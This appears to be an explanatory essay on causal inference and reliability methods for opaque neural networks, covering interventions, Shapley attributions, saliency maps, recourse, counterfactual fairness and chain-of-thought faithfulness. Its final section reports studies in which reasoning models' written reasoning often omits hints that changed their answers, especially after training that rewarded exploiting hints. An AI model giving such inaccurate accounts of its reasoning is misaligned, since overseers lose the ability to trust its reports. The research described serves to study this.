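# Causal inference and reliable machine learning as responses to opaque model behaviour

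## What would explain an opaque model, and what would certify it?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple operations and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error and repeatedly shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The trained network may classify scans, score loan applications or, in a language model, predict the next piece of a text well enough to hold a conversation, but nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Two research traditions address this problem. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how changing one thing affects another, alter a network's input or one of its internal parts, measure the effect on the output, and use the result to explain the network's behaviour. Reliability researchers try to predict or bound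 what a network will do, often without explaining it.

Anyone who has a network's file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) therefore grants that networks are "fully transparent" as mathematics, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes this transparency as numerically trivial, in the sense that a person can inspect the weights but cannot survey them. The training procedure is also known, and students write their own versions of it in a first course. The opaque part is the algorithm that training produced and how the weights carry it out. A programmer starts with an algorithm and writes code for it, whereas a network's algorithm has to be found after training has set the weights. Watching the training is not enough to find it, since even designers with full access to the process may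 not understand how the network learns, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

Large language models are hard to explain only partly because they have billions of weights. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows that much smaller networks can be hard to explain too. One network in it has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers could deduce from the weights alone that it errs about once in 13,000 tries, and measurement agreed. They believed they more or less understood a network with 32 weights. A third network, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. After substantial effort, the researchers could describe 5 of its 16 internal units, and most of those 5 track a running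 maximum with some recent number left out. They did not consider the network as a whole understood.

Complaints about opacity tend to mix up three questions. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the network gave this output for this input. A researcher may want to know what the network computes inside, over a whole class of inputs. A hospital about to install a network needs to know how it will behave on patients it has not yet seen. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For the 432-weight network, someone could find by trial that raising the third number changes a particular answer, and still not know the algorithm. ARC knows what five units do but cannot derive the error rate from that. The 95.3% figure came from running the network, which requires no understanding of how it works.

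### A network as a causal model

Networks compute in layers, each taking the numbers that the previous one produced. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and Y is the output. H₁ and H₂ are lists of numbers, called activations, that the layers compute between input and output.

Written like this, the network is already a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) spell out the correspondence in *The Hydra Effect*. The network's inputs are "exogenous" variables, which get their values from outside the model, and its activations and outputs are "endogenous" variables, which the equations determine. The full definition adds a probability distribution over the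 exogenous variables, which for a language model is a distribution over prompts. The causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it, is the diagram of the computation.

An intervention replaces one of the equations with a constant. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(H = h′) means replacing the equation for H with the value h′, leaving every other equation alone, and recomputing whatever depends on H. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, a and b, one activation H = max(0, a − b), and the output Y = b + H, which always equals the larger input. For a = 5 and b = 3, the activation is 2 and the output is 5. Under do(H = 0), the output drops to 3, and a no longer influences it, because a affects Y only through H. (A variable in this position is called a mediator.) In ordinary runs where H happens to be 0, a is no larger than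 b, so the network still gives the right answer. A table of ordinary runs contains only these observed cases and doesn't show what happens when H is set to 0. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that an ordinary probabilistic model describes future observations of the same unchanged system, while a causal model also predicts how the system reacts to interventions.

Researchers in medicine or economics can rarely run such experiments at will. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day, and an economist cannot replay a recession with a different interest rate. Researchers instead observe some of the variables, argue for a causal graph, and worry about what they failed to measure. McGrath and colleagues observe that conditions for neural networks are "almost the opposite". The analyst knows the full causal model, including every parameter, can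 read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. Randomness is not a great obstacle, because any random draws a network uses can be added to the model as exogenous variables.

An opaque model has a great many variables, and apart from the inputs and outputs, they have no obvious meaning. Researchers have not settled whether to intervene on a single unit, a combination of units or an entire layer. McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers and thought this probably too coarse. The replacement value also matters. Setting an activation to zero may have a different effect from replacing it with one copied from another prompt, and the difference can reflect the experimenter's procedure more than the variable's role.

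### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose a network forecasts rain from a barometer reading. Lowering the reading raises the forecast chance of rain, so the reading is a cause of the forecast, but changing it has no effect on whether it rains. Interventions on a network reveal the network's own equations, which may not resemble the causal structure of the weather. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally.

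The two systems meet when a network's inputs affect one another in the world. Suppose a credit model takes both employment and income as inputs. Someone can edit the employment field and leave income alone, but if the applicant really lost her job, her income would fall too, and the score would respond to both changes. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) addresses such predictions by using a structural causal model to describe how the inputs depend on each other. Even perfect access to the network's weights would not supply that description, so it has to come from knowledge of jobs and incomes, with the usual difficulties of learning causes from the world.

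### The causal ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on the internals of language models, with refusal as its running example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Suppose a researcher wants to know which activations are responsible for refusing. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer, and let y = 1 if the model refuses and y = 0 if it complies.

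*Association.* The researcher runs many prompts, records h and y for each, and fits a simple classifier that predicts y from h. If knowing h improves the prediction, then p(y | h) differs from p(y), and refusal is decodable from this layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that later layers use the information. Joshi and colleagues cite an example from BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could read parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, yet removing the information such classifiers use had little effect on the model's own predictions.

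In an *intervention*, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. A rise shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that h is the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways might also produce refusal, or that the effect would hold for a new style of jailbreak.

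For a *counterfactual* question, the researcher takes a single prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak worked, with its recorded activations h₀ and harmful answer y₀, and asks what change in the activations would have produced a refusal in that run. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. The researcher infers the background conditions from the observed run (abduction), sets the variable to its new value (action), and recomputes the outcome with those conditions held fixed (prediction). The answer applies only to this run, and extending it to other prompts takes further argument.

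Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about a network's internals remain largely unverifiable, because overwriting an activation performs the action step without the structural model that the other two steps require. This seems too strict for raw activations. A deterministic network's only outside condition is its input, which is recorded, and as Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. In the toy network, we can calculate that the output for a = 5 and b = 3 would have been 3 had H been 0, without inferring any unknown conditions. If a language model picks its words at random, we can store the random draws and reuse them. The objection is stronger when the variable is a concept. "Had the model not registered the request as harmful" does not specify a particular set of activation values, so somebody must first say how the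 concept relates to the activations and what else should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when overwriting activations coincides with counterfactual reasoning in current architectures.

Published claims often sound as if they belong a rung higher on the causal ladder than the experiments behind them. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supported, or 47.0% after they discounted conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are uncertain because a language model did the primary labelling, seven models labelling the same claims agreed only moderately, and the study counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study measures how a hurried reader could interpret the wording, and it does not show that half the findings are wrong.

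### Estimands and identifiability

The question "Does this layer matter for refusal?" has no definite answer until the researcher specifies an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. One example is the refusal rate over a given set of prompts when h takes the value h̃. An experiment with finitely many prompts gives an estimate of that quantity. Before estimating it, the researcher has to check whether it is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence and assumptions allow only one answer. Answers may still differ in ways the researcher has declared harmless, such as the order in which a layer's units are numbered.

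The classic way to fail is confounding, where a common cause produces a correlation between two things that do not affect each other. Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this for refusal, which the following invented numbers illustrate. Of 100 prompts, 50 mention a weapon, and an early layer contains a variable c that is 1 for those prompts and 0 for the rest. In network A, c sets another variable h, and h sets refusal. In network B, c sets h and also triggers refusal by a separate route, while h has no effect on refusal. Both networks refuse exactly the 50 prompts with h = 1. A classifier that reads h therefore predicts refusal perfectly in both, and recording h and refusal for any number of further prompts would not distinguish the networks. Let the estimand be the refusal rate under do(h := 0), where we force h to 0 on every prompt. It is zero in network A and still 50% in network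 B, so this single intervention distinguishes them.

Data about the world can also fit several causal models, and the intervention that would decide between them may be impossible to carry out. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) works through a table for two yes-or-no variables, D and B. When D is 0, B is 1 in 78 of 112 cases; when D is 1, B is 1 in only 54 of 144. The table is not enough to conclude that D lowers B, because several causal models reproduce it exactly. The paper builds these models from neural networks, and in one of them the arrow runs from B to D, so changing D would have no effect on B.

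Researchers can intervene directly on the inside of a network, which is a large advantage. Intervening may still not narrow the candidate explanations to one, since two separate pathways can each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Three strengths of assurance

A hospital that knows which activations drive a model's diagnoses still does not know how often those diagnoses will be wrong. Evidence about the error rate can be, from weakest to strongest, a test score, a statistical guarantee or a proof.

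A test score is the share of right answers on some sample of inputs. ARC's score of 95.3%, for example, applies to sequences of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Someone who plans to use the network on sequences whose largest numbers are nearly equal has no reason to rely on that score.

A statistical guarantee adds a margin and an error rate. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee uses as a starting point. Draw n inputs independently from a stated distribution, score each result between 0 and 1, and take the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average lies within

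√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average over the whole distribution. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400 inputs. Nothing about the network appears in the formula, which is why the guarantee works just as well for a model that nobody understands. Its conditions concern the sampling. The draws must come from the distribution on which the model will be used, and the tester must fix n beforehand; checking the running average and stopping when it looks good voids the result, although Asiaee also gives wider intervals that survive this habit. The guarantee is about an average, so it is compatible with disastrous answers on rare inputs. Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of candidate answers to each output, comes with guarantees of a related statistical kind.

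Explanations can have such guarantees too. Asiaee treats the score of an interpretability experiment as an average over stated distributions of both inputs and interventions, and puts an interval around it. Changing the rule for choosing interventions changes the claim, even if the network and the explanation stay the same.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including rare ones, and involves no sampling error. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs for software and hardware, also has methods for neural networks. Researchers use "certificate" to mean either a proof or a statistical guarantee with a stated error rate. A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. For example, one can prove that small changes to an image never alter the label a network gives it, even if that label is wrong.

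### One network, explained and certified separately

A model's performance can be certified without explaining how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. Doing so gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. Because this check covers every input, it proves the accuracy figure rather than estimating it. But it treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't show how the network finds the largest number.

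The team also worked out how the network finds the largest of the four numbers. Its attention mechanism, which sets how much each number contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one less than it, so the largest gets the most weight. A second component copies the number with the most weight to the output. An intervention supported this account. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, removing the part of attention that depends on position should not reduce accuracy. When the researchers set that part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

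This explanation of a network is about as good as one could ask for, but it does not by itself bound the error rate. The weights also contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out, and these might combine to make some answers wrong. Anyone who uses the explanation to build a proof without checking every case has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. A proof that used only a little of the explanation certified an accuracy of 95.3%. One that used all of it certified 70.2%, and a variant with a cruder bound on the leftover error certified about 0.0003%. The networks are actually right more than 99.9% of the time.

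The explanation reduces the computation needed for a proof. Trying every input took roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, while the proof of 95.3% took 2²⁵, some four million times fewer. For larger models, that reduction determines whether a proof is possible at all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-piece prompts, more than any computer will ever be able to try.

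## Which inputs caused a decision?

An explanation for the rejected loan applicant doesn't need to mention weights or activations. Many explanation methods therefore treat the model as a function f of its inputs, called features, and compare its outputs on altered inputs. Some produce a feature attribution, a number for each feature that represents its share of responsibility for the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, an altered input that would have received a different decision.

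### Dividing a prediction among features

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. It describes only tiny changes, but an applicant may want to know why her score is so far below the average. Shapley values assign each feature a share of that gap. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

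In a model, the players are the features. Let them join one at a time in some order, record how far each one moves the expected output when it joins, and average these movements over all possible orders. For feature i among n features, the result is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of other features. Here v(T) is the expected output when only the features in T have their actual values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features join before i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between this output and the average output.

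The formula does not specify how to compute v(T), and most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the absent features need substitute values. *Conditioning* averages the output over cases that share the known values: v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]. *Intervening* sets the features in T to their values and draws the others from the whole population, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic: v(T) = E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)]. The two methods give the same value when the features are independent.

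Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how they come apart in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and they are always equal. The model is f = x₁. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and v takes these values:

| Features present | v by conditioning | v by intervening |
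|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it joins first and by 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. x₂ also gets 0.25, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. With intervention, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. The results differ because conditioning measures how much learning a feature's value changes one's expectation of the output, while intervention measures how much setting that input changes the output itself.

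Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for intervening. A program's inputs cause its output, and someone can type in any value regardless of the applicant's real circumstances, so we can do the calculation without knowing how the features affect one another in the world. They consider it a flaw that conditioning gives 0.25 to x₂, which the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, then drawn the absent features independently as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right calculation, and that researchers such as Aas and colleagues were improving the wrong one when they built better estimates of the conditional version.

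Defenders of conditioning object that intervening runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, half the draws used to compute v for x₂ alone combine x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, a pair that never occurs. With real data, the draws might include a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience, a case where no training example constrains the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that the two camps also disagree about indirect influence. Some researchers want to credit a feature even if changing it alone would not change the output, while others find such credit paradoxical.

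The right choice may depend on the use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health-survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index. Conditioning still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model does use. This would mislead someone debugging the model, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature the developers excluded.

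Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments, one favouring each version. In the first, they fitted a model of default risk to data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the population mean in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the intervening ranking. This is true almost by definition, because in a linear model the intervening value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its mean, and resetting the feature to its mean lowers the prediction by exactly that amount.

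The experiment that favoured conditioning used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model had dropped. A less sparse model spread the credit without conditioning, so a biologist could also solve the problem by choosing a different model.

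Neither version covers cases where changing one feature in the world also changes others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) handles these cases with a causal graph of the features. Suppose that in the example x₂ causes x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 then makes x₁ equal 1 as well, and each feature gets 0.25. If instead x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does nothing to x₁, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the direction of causation has to come from other knowledge.

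Recent releases of common SHAP software compute interventional Shapley values by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Packages that compute the conditional version have to estimate a distribution for every group of features, and those reviewed in the paper provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version used. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a positive value for x₂ means the model uses x₂.

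### What an attribution leaves open

Shapley values are easy to misread even when the version is clear. In a linear model, an applicant whose income equals the population mean gets an intervening value of zero for income, even though a raise might get her the loan. The zero means only that her income does not help explain why her score differs from the average. *Null importance* (2026) points out that, more generally, the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the definition of v. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a published misreading from a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

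Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the trouble extends well beyond zeros. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over some baseline distribution of inputs. It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The theorem also has two conditions:

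- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any candidate behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

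Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near its current value. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Any rule that decides from the attribution alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin toss already achieves equality.

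An example with income as the only feature shows why. Let the baseline be an applicant who earns 20 and scores 0.4, and let the applicant in question earn 50 and score 0.6. Completeness fixes the attribution for income at 0.2. In one model, the score might rise steadily from 20 to 50 and beyond, while in another it peaks at 40 and is already falling at 50. The attribution is 0.2 in both models, even though a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

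A worst-case theorem might not matter for networks trained in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test inputs, and measured the true local behaviour by moving one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They then tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around the input. Every method was near chance on the image datasets.

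One alternative is to pick a precise question and run the model on enough inputs to answer it. For example, a test of whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an X-ray classifier takes about 20,000 runs to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The method requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

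Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the same model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that importance rankings depended on the random seed in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens because some features are correlated. When two features carry nearly the same information, chance can determine which one a model relies on more, and in the extreme case each ranks higher half the time. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and always place one feature above the other. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models gives stable results, but only by reporting such features as tied.

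This matters more to a scientist than to someone applying to a bank. Each ranking may be correct for its own model, and the applicant has little use for an average over models that the bank never deployed. But a scientist who reads a ranking as a discovery about the world may be reporting a chance result of training.

### Saliency maps

In an image, each pixel is a feature, and the attributions form a picture called a saliency map. Highlighting the bird in a photograph does not show that a map reflects what the network has learned, because an edge detector also picks out the bird without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A fully randomised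 network serves as a null model, a system known to lack the learned mechanism. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird remained recognisable after several layers were randomised, although the signed pixel values no longer correlated with the original ones.

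*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that the choice of images confounds the weight test. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may reasonably do the same. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps of trained and random networks should differ. In one, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. The maps of untrained networks covered both objects. After training, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the relevant one.

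Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the scoring is also flawed. The test rewards dissimilarity between the maps before and after randomisation, so a method that produced pure noise would score very well. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass blank both times, but the test penalises that similarity. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, yet it did better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the highlighted regions and measured how the output changed.

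The original finding still holds for the standard images, where someone who sees only a guided backpropagation map cannot tell whether the network was trained. This finding does not justify discarding the method for every task. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because noise also passes.

A barely visible change to an image can also give it the attribution map of an unrelated image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for changes to a photograph that would reproduce a target map from another picture while leaving the model's output almost fixed. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically moved by about a thousandth.

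The attribution methods correctly calculated the gradient for the altered image. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to the curvature of the surface formed by inputs that share an output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, which bends so sharply that the gradient changes direction substantially within a very short distance. When they computed the maps on a smoothed version of the network, they largely recovered the original maps.

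Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) derive a general condition from this kind of observation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might label other inputs, given the set of models the user considers possible. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function could take any value a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that gradients and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Adding more explanations does not solve the problem if their number is finite. An attribution therefore needs to come with a guarantee, obtained some other way, about the model's simplicity.

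### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

An applicant may care less about shares of responsibility than about what would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for this purpose in 2017. In the version that Günther and colleagues analyse, the explanation for an input x₀ is the nearest input with a different label. One looks for the smallest change v, by some measure of distance, such that

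label(x₀ + v) ≠ label(x₀)

A search program may return an input that is not quite the nearest. Anyone with access to the model can verify the counterfactual by running the model on x₀ + v, but the counterfactual concerns only that one altered input.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe how people infer more from an explanation than it guarantees. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 learns that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold in two years, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. Both assumptions can fail if the model has a jagged boundary between approval and refusal, even though the explanation was correct.

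The proposed remedy is a card that gives the advice together with the conditions under which it stays valid. In an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice on one applicant's card is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, but a change of job may alter the decision. The card provides a guarantee about the model's decision that a bare counterfactual lacks, but it does not cover how her actions would change her circumstances.

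Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to obtain a better decision. Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that it needs a causal model of the world, because acting on one feature may change others. Suppose a bank approves a loan when income plus savings reaches 100, and an applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 22, which leaves her 18 short. A counterfactual explanation that changes only income gives 18 as the raise she needs. But if each unit of extra income also adds 0.2 units of savings, a raise of r closes 1.2r of the gap, so she needs only 18 / 1.2 = 15.

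This is a counterfactual calculation in Pearl's three steps. Let savings equal 0.2 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects her savings. Her current income of 60 and savings of 22 give u = 22 − 12 = 10 (abduction). We then set her income to 75 (action). Her savings become 15 + 10 = 25, and the total is 75 + 25 = 100 (prediction).

Ignoring the causal link made the advice too demanding here, but it can also make the advice fail. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and each unit of extra income *reduces* her savings by 0.2, a raise of 18 brings her to 78 + 18.4 = 96.4, and the bank refuses her again. She would need a raise of 22.5. The size and sign of this effect have to come from evidence about how people save, and an average over many people may be wrong for her.

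### Did a protected attribute cause the decision?

The same reasoning applies when an applicant suspects discrimination. Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not rule it out, because other features may carry the same information. A Shapley value computed by intervening on the inputs is zero by definition for a deleted field. One computed by conditioning may be positive, but that shows a correlation, not an effect of the attribute.

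Counterfactual fairness is about the person rather than the field. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had her protected attribute been different, with everything that depends on the attribute changed accordingly. For example, the applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 22 might belong to a disadvantaged group. In this example, with invented numbers, her group membership has lowered her income by 10 through discrimination in hiring, and her savings by 6 because her family had less to pass on. Each extra unit of income again adds 0.2 to savings. Outside the group, she would have had an income of 70 and savings of 22 + 2 + 6 = 30, and the bank would have approved the loan. Her group membership therefore caused the refusal, even though the bank's rule uses only income and savings.

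Some may object that a lender is entitled to consider income, whatever produced it. Path-specific effects allow for this by changing the attribute only along chosen routes through the causal graph. Her total would be 60 + 28 = 88 along the inheritance route alone and 70 + 24 = 94 along the income route alone. Neither reaches 100, so someone who considers only one of the routes unfair will conclude that she would still have been refused. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, consider the ability to express such differences a strength of causal graphs. People who accept disparities based on observed merit and people who want to correct historical inequality can state exactly which paths they disagree about.

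They may also disagree about the graph. If part of the income gap comes from the applicant's region rather than her group membership, the effect of membership on income might be 5 instead of 10. Her counterfactual total would then be 65 + 29 = 94, and her membership would not have caused the refusal. Data on incomes and savings may fit either graph.

Binkyte and colleagues support causal methods with an example that is open to the same dispute. In COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, Black defendants were more likely to be classified as high-risk. The researchers suggest that a causal model might identify heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods as a confounder. But if race affects where people live, and so how heavily the police watch them, policing is a mediator and its influence is part of the effect of race. Whether policing is treated as a confounder or a mediator changes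 how much of the disparity is attributed to race.

No experiment can test what the bank would have decided had the loan applicant been of another race. She can take a better-paid job and see what happens to her savings, but nobody can rerun her life in another group. An experimenter can send identical applications under different names, but this measures how the decision responds to a name, not to decades of schooling, hiring and inheritance. It is also unclear whether the counterfactual should hold her parents, town or school fixed. An auditor can still compute the verdict under each causal graph that the parties find plausible. The dispute over the graph matters to the case only if these verdicts differ, and then better access to the bank's model will not settle it.

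## Does a language model's stated reasoning show what caused its answer?

A language model given an exam question often writes several sentences of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write especially long ones through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A chain of thought is output from the same opaque network as the answer, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached that answer, even if it reads like one. Researchers call it faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed.

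The text can at least affect the answer. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. Let Q be the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. Leaving random draws aside,

R = f(Q), A = g(Q, R)

The reasoning is a mediator between the question and the answer, but the question is still in the input when the model computes the answer. A phrase in the question can therefore affect the answer directly, whatever the reasoning contains.

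The standard tests date from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, added a cue to Q that favoured one answer and estimated how often R mentioned the cue when it changed the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, replaced R with an altered text r′ and estimated how often the answer changed, meaning that g(Q, r′) differed from g(Q, R). A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because R may determine the answer without mentioning the cue, or mention the cue without affecting the answer.

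### Adding a cue to the question

In one version of Turpin and colleagues' test, the prompt included solved examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. This pattern shifted the models' answers to new questions, but their written reasoning justified those answers on other grounds.

A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes this to rule out the simple causal graph question → reasoning → answer, because the cue and the answer vary while the reasoning stays roughly constant. However, the reasoning may vary too. A cue that favours option A can lead the model to write an argument for A, which can then produce the answer. The argument would be a cause of the answer but would not reveal why it favoured A. To separate the two routes, an experimenter could take the reasoning from a run without the cue, delete any stated conclusion, and paste it into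 the prompt with the cue. If the model still answers A, the cue affects the answer directly.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied the cue test to reasoning models. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same option before, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

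*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises those results and repeats the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted it as influential if the model changed its answer to that option, which happened in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the variation. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged hints presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time, but acknowledged hints presented as coming from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time.

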